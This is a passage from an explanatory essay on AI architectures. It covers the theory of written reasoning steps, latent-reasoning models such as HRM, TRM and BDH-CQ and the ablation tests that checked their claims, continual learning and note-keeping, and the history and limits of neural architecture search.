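If the model writes out the row after every swap, each step needs only the last row and the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to simulate any finite automaton. More generally, if $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$, then

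$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. A logarithmic number of written steps adds little to what a transformer can solve. A polynomial number, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, lets transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. The left-hand result assumes a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head gives equal weight to every position it selects.

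These results show that language models can't carry out complex algorithms when they have to answer in a single pass. This limit doesn't apply to systems that reason in text, though people sometimes cite the results as if it applied to all language models.

The limit on a single pass is also less severe than it sounds, because a network could merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merge the results, halving the list each round. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 60-layer network could handle $2^{30}$ swaps, or about a billion. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut, such as working out whether a statement follows from a long list of if–then rules. The parity experiments also showed that training may not find suitable weights even when they exist.

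The better argument against written steps is that they can require too much computation. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical. The model also has to reduce thousands of internal numbers to one token at every step. For these reasons, some researchers prefer latent reasoning, in which a network repeatedly updates its internal state and writes down only the answer.

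### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known attempt at latent reasoning came from Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, call chain of thought "a crutch", because one bad step can derail everything after it. Their model, HRM, has two small networks inspired by brain areas that work at different speeds. The fast network, which they describe as doing detailed computation, updates a state $z_L$ at every step:

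$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle and $z_H$ is the state of the slow network, which is supposed to do the abstract planning. The slow network waits until the fast one has taken $T$ steps and largely settled, then updates its own state:

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

This changes the fast network's instructions, so it starts working towards a different result.

In each pass of an outer loop, both networks run for a few of these cycles, and HRM then produces an answer. During training, the system compares this answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and continues from the states it has reached, for up to 16 passes per puzzle. The model also learns to produce a signal that can stop the loop earlier.

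HRM has only 27 million parameters. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the test of inferring hidden rules from coloured grids, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They also claimed nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku after training on 1,000 examples, while the language models they tested solved none of the puzzles. However, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites a figure of 55% from their work for the same number of training puzzles.

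In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, a team led by Konstantin Schürholt checked these claims and examined the system's components. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team considered the first score impressive for such a small model.

They then replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. With only one pass through the outer loop, the transformer and HRM did equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

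The outer loop mattered far more. Going from no refinement to one round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both made only one pass on the test.

The comparison with language models was also unequal. HRM trains on the examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the answers, whereas a language model first gets those examples in its prompt. To solve a puzzle, HRM receives only the puzzle's label and the new grid, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. When the team trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it scored 31%, compared with the roughly 40% that Wang and colleagues had reported for the full system. Most of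 its performance therefore came from fitting the test puzzles, and training on the others added a modest amount.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that HRM plans. HRM tends to stop at the first stable state it reaches, and some of these states correspond to wrong solutions. A system that plans would be expected to detect a contradiction and backtrack.

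### Removing the hierarchy

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that keeps its current answer and a separate working state between steps. The network updates the working state six times, then uses it to revise the answer. She argues that HRM's two states were always an answer and a working state, so they can be explained without appealing to planning or the brain.

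TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0% and 4.9%) but much worse than Grok 4 (66.7% and 16.0%). On the hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM scored 87.4%, compared with 55% for HRM.

In her tests on Sudoku, using separate networks for the two updates lowered TRM's accuracy to 82.4%, and doubling the number of layers lowered it to 79.5%, probably because bigger networks memorised the small training set. Accuracy fell to 56.5% when she trained TRM with HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients, which considers only the last two updates, so much of HRM's weakness came from its training method.

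Like HRM, TRM depends on each puzzle's label. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing the label with a blank or random one reduces the score to zero. Voting over 1,000 predictions, made on altered versions of each puzzle, adds nearly 11 points to TRM's score.

One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests seemed to show that two states were necessary, because accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when she kept only one. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found another explanation. They thought that the separate answer state helped mainly by slowing the flow of information to the output, which made memorising harder. They built a model with a single state $s$ and one update rule, which (leaving out a normalisation step) is

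$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s + x)$$

The rate $a$ differs across the components of $s$. At $a = 1$, a component holds only the network's latest output. At $a = 1/49$, the slowest rate, an output from 30 steps ago still has $(48/49)^{30} \approx 54\%$ of its original weight. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the components. With the same number of parameters and amount of computation, it beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku, and TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points.

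The two states were therefore unnecessary, but a division between fast and slow information was still useful. Finding this out required testing whether something simpler could do the job of the named part. Removing the part without a replacement made TRM much worse, which would have wrongly suggested that the part was necessary. Claims about any designed part of a cognitive architecture, including claims that a module plans or reasons, need the same kind of test.

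The results come from small puzzles, so they don't settle whether hierarchy helps elsewhere, though Glass and colleagues cite a language-modelling study that favours computing at two speeds. The outer loop has more general support, and ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". But language models that check and revise their written reasoning already refine their answers, so the outer loop's success doesn't mean these models lack a crucial mechanism.

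### Learning a rule without training on it

BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway announced in August 2026, addresses HRM's dependence on labels. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a model with 150 million parameters that reads a puzzle's examples one after another and updates a memory $S$ as it goes. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly updating a separate state $H$:

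$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)$$

Here $D_t$ is the $t$-th example and $S_K$ is the memory after all $K$ examples. The functions $U$ and $F$ don't change during use, so the model can attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on.

It solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%.

| Model | Parameters | Public ARC-AGI-1 score | How it learns a test puzzle's rule | Cost per puzzle |
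|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | Trains on the examples | $1.48 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | Trains on the examples | $1.76 |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Reads the examples | $0.0007 to $0.0027 |

By mid-2026, the best language models had scored over 97% on ARC-AGI-1, so Pathway's main claim is about cost. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 a puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds per puzzle on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. That is about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort after a July price cut, though Luna scored 34.2% and BDH-CQ scored 29.5% (118 out of 400). But they also give a cost of $0.00265 for BDH-CQ's standard setting, which had the same score. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be only about three times cheaper than Luna.

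Nobody outside Pathway can easily tell why it works, because the company keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The outside auditors who reproduced the score had no access to the weights and are co-authors of the paper. The most useful comparison would be with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, but the published comparisons are with models that differ in much more than their architecture.

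Engdahl and colleagues carefully tested what the model learns from examples. It could apply a new mapping between as many as eight colours without a mistake. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one of 24 outputs right. On another set of eight-bar puzzles, adding one eight-bar example, which a person who understood sorting wouldn't need, raised the number correct from none to 13 of 24.

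The model was also unreliable at combining rules. It reflected a pattern in all 72 tests and moved one in all 72, but did both together in only 47. On another benchmark, it solved some but not all of the test grids for 52 of 160 puzzles, which suggests it often failed to learn a rule it could apply consistently. Looping and a writable memory don't seem to be enough to give a small network the flexible concepts Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

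### Why networks forget

BDH-CQ can store a new rule in memory, but its weights don't change. Making lasting changes to weights is difficult because new training often destroys what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Even a network with two weights can have this problem. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, both weights start at zero, and it is trained to output 1 for the input $(1, 1)$. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The network is then trained to output 0 for the input $(1, 0)$. Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. The network now gets the second example right, but its output for the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

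The weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ would get both examples right, and training on both together would find them. Training only on the second never raises $w_2$. In a language model, a huge number of facts and skills share the same weights, so training on a little new data can damage unrelated ones. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old data with the new, but then learning even a little new data requires a lot of extra training.

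The brain may avoid this by keeping new memories separate at first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experience, which helps transfer memories to the neocortex.

### Memory at several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues want to build something similar into a network's weights. They point out that an ordinary transformer has memory that updates at only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token, but the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. They consider these the two extremes of a range and propose adding memory that updates at speeds in between.

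Their design, the continuum memory system, replaces a transformer's feedforward block with several blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update after every hundred tokens, another after every ten thousand, and a third after every million. The fastest block learns new facts quickly but soon overwrites them, while the slowest changes little and so keeps older knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues argue that because information passes between the blocks, the network can partly recover what a fast block has forgotten.

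The Hope model combines this memory with a module that learns how to change itself. People choose the update rule for an ordinary network, but in Hope, training in the outer loop also shapes the rule that the module uses to update itself in the inner loop.

Behrouz and colleagues report promising results from testing Hope on learning new languages, learning to recognise new categories in stages, and answering questions about a new collection of texts. But learning a few languages or categories in sequence is much easier than learning a profession over several years. Researchers also need to test whether Hope's many update speeds help by comparing it with a network of the same size whose blocks all update at one well-chosen rate, similar to how HRM's hierarchy was tested.

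Feng and colleagues' more modest method updates part of an ordinary transformer during use. It can store which token followed which, but this falls well short of forming new concepts from experience.

### Whether notes and retraining are enough

Continual learning is one of the most common candidates for the single missing piece of general intelligence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. *Transformer* reports that many researchers consider its absence a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, if not the biggest.

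Jerry Tworek, who used to work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, thinks laboratories currently do the learning on behalf of their models, according to a Chinese account of an interview with him, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). When a model fails at something new, people collect examples of the failure and train it again. He thinks this will always leave gaps, because real work keeps producing combinations of problems that nobody put in the training data.

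Tworek finds both existing ways for a model to learn after release inadequate. Putting information in the prompt is flexible and doesn't damage old skills, but space is limited, and the model loses details whenever it has to condense a long session. Changes to the weights last longer, but they cause forgetting and require far more data than a person would need. He wants a way of learning that is built into the architecture and is both quick and stable.

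The opposing view is that written notes can bridge the time between one model and the next. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model that can read a million tokens at once and uses half of this space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the other half will last

$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days.}$$

By then, the developer may have released a new model. The notes mostly supply information, and this proposal relies on new models for gains in intelligence.

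The theory of written reasoning supports the case for learning through notes. A transformer with fixed weights that can write without limit can simulate any Turing machine, so it could in principle run any learning algorithm and store everything it learns as text. Similarly, a computer can run a new program without any change to its processor. But this shows only that learning is possible with frozen weights. The model would still need a good learning algorithm, and it would have to find and reread the relevant notes each time.

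*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares notes to an aeroplane's fixed wings, which work well even though birds flap theirs. It acknowledges that notes may not close the gap, because context is limited and the right information is hard to find.

Two experiments from 2026 support using notes to learn during use, at least for practical tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents gained far more from transcripts of earlier attempts than from changes to their weights, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar games when its harness kept its earlier reasoning. Neither experiment required months of learning, and the games needed only small concepts.

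Notes seem most likely to fail when a skill is hard to put into words. An experienced mathematician can often tell that an approach is promising without being able to explain why. A note can record that an approach failed, but it may not give the next model that kind of judgement. Periodic retraining could help, because it turns notes and records of past work into changes to the weights. It might still be too slow for original research, where a person's insights one week may depend on those from the week before.

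A good test would be to give two copies of a model several months of work in an unfamiliar field. Both could keep notes, but only one could change its weights. If they improved at the same rate, including on problems where the notes contained no relevant facts, continual learning in the weights would look much less important.

Notes also have an advantage for safety, because people can read and delete them. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for testing and aligning AI systems assume a single model that doesn't change. A model that kept rewriting its own weights could pass a test before release and behave differently a month later.

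### Laboratories betting on new dynamics

Tworek has started a company, Core Automation, with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. It aims to build an architecture that keeps learning after release. Anil also thinks that transformers do too little computation in a single pass. He considers long chains of thought a patch for this, since each extra token adds only one more pass through the layers. The founders say they may keep parts of the transformer, and Anil insists that a new design must run efficiently on real hardware.

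As of the August 2026 interview, these were things they hoped to build, and they had no experimental results to support them. Tworek once thought that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he judged that AGI might arrive in 2025. He now says that reinforcement learning is useful but insufficient. His experience makes that judgement worth taking seriously, but he could be wrong again about what else is needed. He suspects that the brain uses several learning mechanisms, because practising a football kick and understanding a definition seem to work differently. If so, more than one idea may be missing.

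Pathway has published more. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are inherently ill-suited to learning from experience and that reasoning shouldn't have to pass through language. The BDH-CQ experiments support a narrower claim, that a small model can learn some visual rules from examples and apply them with little computation, without writing out its reasoning. Engdahl and colleagues state that early experiments on models with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters show the same kind of scaling as transformers, but their puzzle results come from the 150-million-parameter model. They leave language and mathematical reasoning to future work.

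Sapient has gone further in that direction. Engdahl and colleagues report that HRM-Text, a billion-parameter language model with hierarchical recurrence, does well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. Given what happened with the original HRM, it is important to know how well HRM-Text would do without the hierarchy.

Even if one of these companies is right that a new architecture is necessary, it may not take long to find. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted $t_0$ years will probably last about as long again. In the usual version, the chance that a successor arrives within $t$ years is

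$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{t_0 + t}$$

The transformer is about nine years old, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a discovery as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within about sixteen. He also expects companies to exploit a new design faster than they did the transformer, because they already have the computing power.

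The formula uses only the age of the last discovery, so we can't use it to judge whether anyone is close to the next one. It also assumes that one discovery will be enough, and progress would take longer if several were needed in sequence. Alexander adds that the leading companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. This leaves an opening for start-ups, though Google's work on Nested Learning suggests that large companies are exploring alternatives too.

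## Automated search for network architectures

People designed the transformer and the alternatives that Pathway, Sapient and Google are testing. If general intelligence needs an architecture that nobody has thought of, a computer might find it by building and testing many designs, a method called neural architecture search.

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides methods for automated architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can choose from. The search strategy picks which designs to try. The performance estimate measures how good a design is. The simplest way to get this estimate is to train each design fully and test it on new data, but this takes so much computation that the program can try only a limited number of designs. Researchers therefore look for estimates that need less computation.

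### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le at Google started the modern wave of this research with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. The controller designs an image classifier one layer at a time, choosing the height and width of the layer's filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters, and which earlier layers to take input from.

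The program then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten categories, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from training. The reward $R$ depends on this accuracy. After a batch of $m$ networks, the controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

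where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the choices that describe network $k$ and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to better-than-average networks become more likely. Companies train language models on checkable problems in much the same way.

The controller tried 12,800 image networks, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Its best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people and 3.46% for the best human design in the comparison. People helped with the controller's best network by deciding where it should shrink the image and adding filters to every layer.

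Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, a small network that reads text one word at a time and updates a memory. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Their cell lowered the best published perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, from 66.0 to 62.4. The search space contained about $6 \times 10^{16}$ cells, but Zoph and Le had modelled its template on the LSTM, a popular cell designed by people. The new cell's first steps looked a lot like an LSTM's.

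The image search used an extremely large amount of computation. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports 22,400 GPU-days, which matches 800 GPUs running for 28 days. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives a duration of two weeks, which would halve the total.

### Searching for one cell

To reduce the computation required, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, searched for a single building block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it, each with its own weights, to make a full network. They ran the search with small networks on CIFAR-10, then used the best cells to build a much larger network for ImageNet, a far bigger collection of photographs. This network classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published human design,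 and used 28% less computation than the previous leader. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal et al., 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program starts by training 100 networks built from random cells. It then picks 25 at random, copies the most accurate one, and makes one random change to the copy, such as swapping one operation for another or connecting an operation to a different input. It trains the copy, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network. Removing the oldest instead of the worst keeps the search from concentrating too early on a few good designs.

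Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks in every run. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, and both did better than random search. Evolution improved faster at the start, and the networks it found needed less computation. Each run took 450 GPUs about a week.

### Making the choice continuous

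These methods treat each trained network as a single trial, which yields one number. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found a way to use gradient descent on the design itself. A gradient requires quantities that can change a little at a time, whereas a connection in a cell performs either one operation or another. DARTS therefore starts with every candidate operation on every connection and mixes their outputs:

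$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ set the share of each operation $o$. The problem is then to solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's ordinary weights. For any design $\alpha$, the best weights $w^*(\alpha)$ are those with the lowest loss on the training data. The best design is the one whose trained weights give the lowest loss on separate validation data. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted the design and the weights to the same data, the error rate rose from 2.76% to 3.56% with one procedure and to 4.16% with another.

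An exact solution would require retraining the network after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead alternates between one step on $\alpha$ and one step on $w$. At the end, it keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

| Method | Search strategy | Error on CIFAR-10 | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole network | 3.65% | 22,400 |
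| Zoph and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, cell | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| Real and colleagues | Evolution, cell | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient descent, cell | 2.76% | 4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of 24 random cells | 3.29% | 4 |

The compute needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand in two years. But the best of only 24 random cells (last row) already had a lower error rate than the result of the original 22,400 GPU-day search, which should have worried people. The error rate was lower partly because training methods had also improved.

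### What a cell-based search can and can't express

A DARTS image cell has two inputs and four internal nodes. Each node takes two of the earlier outputs and applies one of seven operations to each. The first node has only one possible pair of inputs, and the others have 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs. The number of cells is therefore

$$(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times (7^2)^4 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

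although some of these are the same cell described in different ways. The network uses one kind of cell that keeps the image the same size and another that shrinks it, which gives about $10^{18}$ combinations.

Picking one of $10^{18}$ designs takes only about 60 bits, so everything the search discovers fits in eight bytes. People specify the rest of the design and how it is trained. The final network always has 20 cells in a row, and each cell takes its input from the two before it. The cells that shrink the image always come a third and two-thirds of the way along. The seven operations are four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (which takes the average or maximum of neighbouring values), and copying. Gradient descent trains every network to name the object in a photograph, using 600 passes through the same data.

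None of the $10^{18}$ designs contains attention, so the search could not have found the transformer, published a year earlier. None keeps a memory from one photograph to the next or changes its weights by a new rule. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that most methods of this type still restrict the search to a cell, because a wider search would be intractable.

In principle, a search could find a network in which high-level structure forms more easily during training. But the workspace in Claude depends on the residual stream, which is part of the network's overall wiring, and a search over the inside of a cell leaves that wiring for people to design.

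### Comparisons with random designs

Early papers rarely tested whether a clever search strategy was necessary. Zoph and Le did find that their controller beat random search. Zoph and colleagues found a smaller gap between the controller and random search in the cell-based space, and took this as a sign that the space was well designed. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) states more generally that searching becomes easier, and even random search can be competitive, when designers build their knowledge of good networks into the space.

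Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more fairly. Liu and colleagues had compared DARTS with the best of 8 random cells on text and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar's first method, random search with early stopping, trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. It evaluated more than 300 designs on text and 700 on images, using about the same computation as DARTS.

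Their other method shares weights between designs. One large network holds weights for every possible operation, and each training step updates only the weights used by one randomly chosen design. Afterwards the program can test thousands of random designs with these weights, without training each one separately, and then train the most promising ones from scratch.

| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
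|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search, as reported by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% |

Most of the apparent advantage of DARTS over random search disappeared. The random methods look a little worse over repeated runs. A second run with shared weights reached a perplexity of only 56.5 on text, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error. DARTS probably does have a small advantage on images. On text, a human-designed LSTM with an improved output layer reached a perplexity of 54.4, better than everything else in the table. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers introducing new search methods, and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

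Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, left out the search altogether and measured how good an average design is. They took eight search methods and five sets of photographs. For each combination, they ran the method eight times, drew eight random designs from the same search space, and trained all of them in the same way. They then calculated the relative improvement in accuracy:

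$$RI = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{search}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{random}}}$$

Across 40 comparisons, covering eight search methods on five datasets, the average improvement of searched designs over random ones ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%. The searched designs were worse on average in 13 of the comparisons, and only one method beat random designs on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The choice of design made some difference, since the worst made over 50% more errors than the best. But better training methods, such as training for longer and hiding patches of the images, made a bigger difference, raising the accuracy of random designs by more than three points. One of eight random designs trained this way reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published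 result at the time.

Next they replaced the usual operations with a deliberately worse set, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure mattered more than the operations the search chose.

These results show that early successes owed much more to human designers than the phrase "automated search" suggests. As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a simpler replacement for the celebrated component did almost as well. Almost every design in these spaces was already good, so there was little left to find. A better search strategy might matter more in a space with many bad designs.

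### Search on transformers

Google researchers led by David So applied evolutionary search to language in 2019. Their search for the Evolved Transformer began with copies of the ordinary transformer, a design already known to be good. The result could match the translation quality of a large transformer with over a third fewer parameters. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), the search used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000. The same paper describes a DARTS-style search that cost about $1,250 and did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

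In 2021, So and colleagues followed it with Primer. This time the evolutionary search edited the transformer as a program built from basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of choosing among ready-made layers. Most of the improvement came from two small changes. One squares the output of a simple function in the feedforward blocks. The other adds a short convolution to the attention heads to mix each token's query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched an ordinary transformer's performance with about a third of the training computation.

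The convolution closely resembles the blending of keys that gave Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models in-context learning. The search therefore found a change that should make induction heads easier to learn, without using any theory of them. This is probably the best evidence that architecture search can help learned structure to form, though an induction head is much simpler than a plan or a concept.

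More recent searches mostly look for ways to reduce the computation that attention needs. Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so many new models are hybrids that combine it with linear attention or similar layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a few attention layers beat models that used only one kind of layer. It also mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one full attention layer after every seven linear ones.

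Designers often set such a ratio before training. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), others start with a trained model and decide which attention layers to keep based on how its layers behave. For Jet-Nemotron (2025), a well-known example, NVIDIA froze the feedforward blocks of a trained transformer and searched for the layers where full attention mattered most, then for the best replacement in the others. It reported accuracy similar to that of leading models of the same size, and text generation up to about 50 times as fast on very long inputs. Starting from a trained model also reduces the compute needed for the search, because the program doesn't have to train each candidate from random weights. *DASH* (2026) offers a DARTS-style search for hybrid attention that takes minutes on one GPU.

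Other searches aim at small models or limited hardware. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a design found by searching for parameter efficiency scored at least 1.2 points higher on reasoning questions than other models with about 500 million parameters. *LLMForge* (2026) describes a search that accounts for the hardware in small devices.

The largest recent example is *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), in which NVIDIA's researchers shrank a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that a compressed version would fit in 24 gigabytes of memory. They used gradient descent to choose which parts of the larger model to keep. The loss combined a penalty for missing the memory budget with a measure of how well the smaller model imitated a teacher model. A search like this cannot reward an ability that the teacher lacks.

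Searching over transformers has therefore made them more efficient, and sometimes slightly more accurate, but none of this work reports a new kind of ability. Efficiency still matters a lot if the scaling hypothesis is right, because a company can spend the savings on a bigger model or more training. Small improvements of this kind also account for much of the fall in computing costs that Genewein and colleagues describe.

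Some widely used architectures came from search. The image classifiers EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, both from 2019, started from networks that a program found by searching spaces people had built from earlier designs. In language models, search has mainly supplied parts. Several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models use Primer's squared function, and many other models use Swish, a function that people had already proposed before an automated search at Google made it popular in 2017. People designed the transformer and its main alternatives. However, companies keep the designs of their leading models secret, so search may have contributed more than outsiders know.

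### Structure that appears late

A search can select only for what its performance estimate detects, and testing thousands of designs requires an estimate that takes little compute. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, fully training one image network took four GPU-hours. Early stopping reduced the average GPU time per design to 19 minutes, and shared weights reduced it to less than one minute.

Estimates that use little compute can badly misrank similar designs. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS four times, the cell that looked best after 100 passes through the data was the worst of the four after 600. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs at two depths. Some moved up to 18 places in the ranking, and roughly a quarter of all pairs swapped order. This matters for DARTS, which searches with 8 cells but builds its final network with 20. Changing only the random seed reshuffled the ranking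 about as much, so some of the disagreement between depths was noise.

The problem is likely to be worse for structure that appears suddenly during training. Induction heads took at least about 2.5 billion tokens to form in Olsson and colleagues' transformers, so a search that trained each candidate on one billion tokens would have measured no benefit from an architecture that supports them. Primer's convolution may have improved results early because it directly performs part of the induction circuit's computation. A design whose only advantage was eventually forming better scientific concepts might perform no better than its rivals in a short test, or slightly worse if its extra components slowed early learning.

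Defenders of search can reply that people chose these limits and can relax them. Primer's space of basic operations was already much broader than a choice of cells. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) proposes broadening the search space with a grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a larger structure, much as a sentence can expand into a subject and a verb. A few such rules can generate both a network's overall structure and its details. Researchers can also search over learning rules, or ask a language model to propose designs.

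But richer spaces are harder to search. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* found that even in a fairly modest space of transformer designs, the search had trouble converging when the space grew too large. Narrow spaces work well because people have already removed most of the bad designs, but they may have removed unfamiliar good ones too. Benson-Tilsen makes the same objection to reruns of evolution that use little compute.

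*NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) collects benchmarks that store or predict the results of training many designs, so a researcher can simulate an entire search on an ordinary processor. These benchmarks are good for comparing search strategies, but they don't help much with a new kind of architecture, because somebody has to train examples of it before anyone can store or predict their results.

More computation could also make the tests less shallow. The robot models that Zholus and colleagues trained couldn't push an object towards a target until training had used about $10^{22}$ FLOP. Giving that much to each of 20,000 candidates, the number in Real and colleagues' runs, would take

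$$20{,}000 \times 10^{22} = 2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 40% of what xAI used to train Grok 4. A large company could afford this. But if the important differences appeared only in runs as big as Grok 4's, the same search would cost as much as 20,000 of those runs. Whether brute force is practical depends on how early the missing structure would show itself, which nobody knows.

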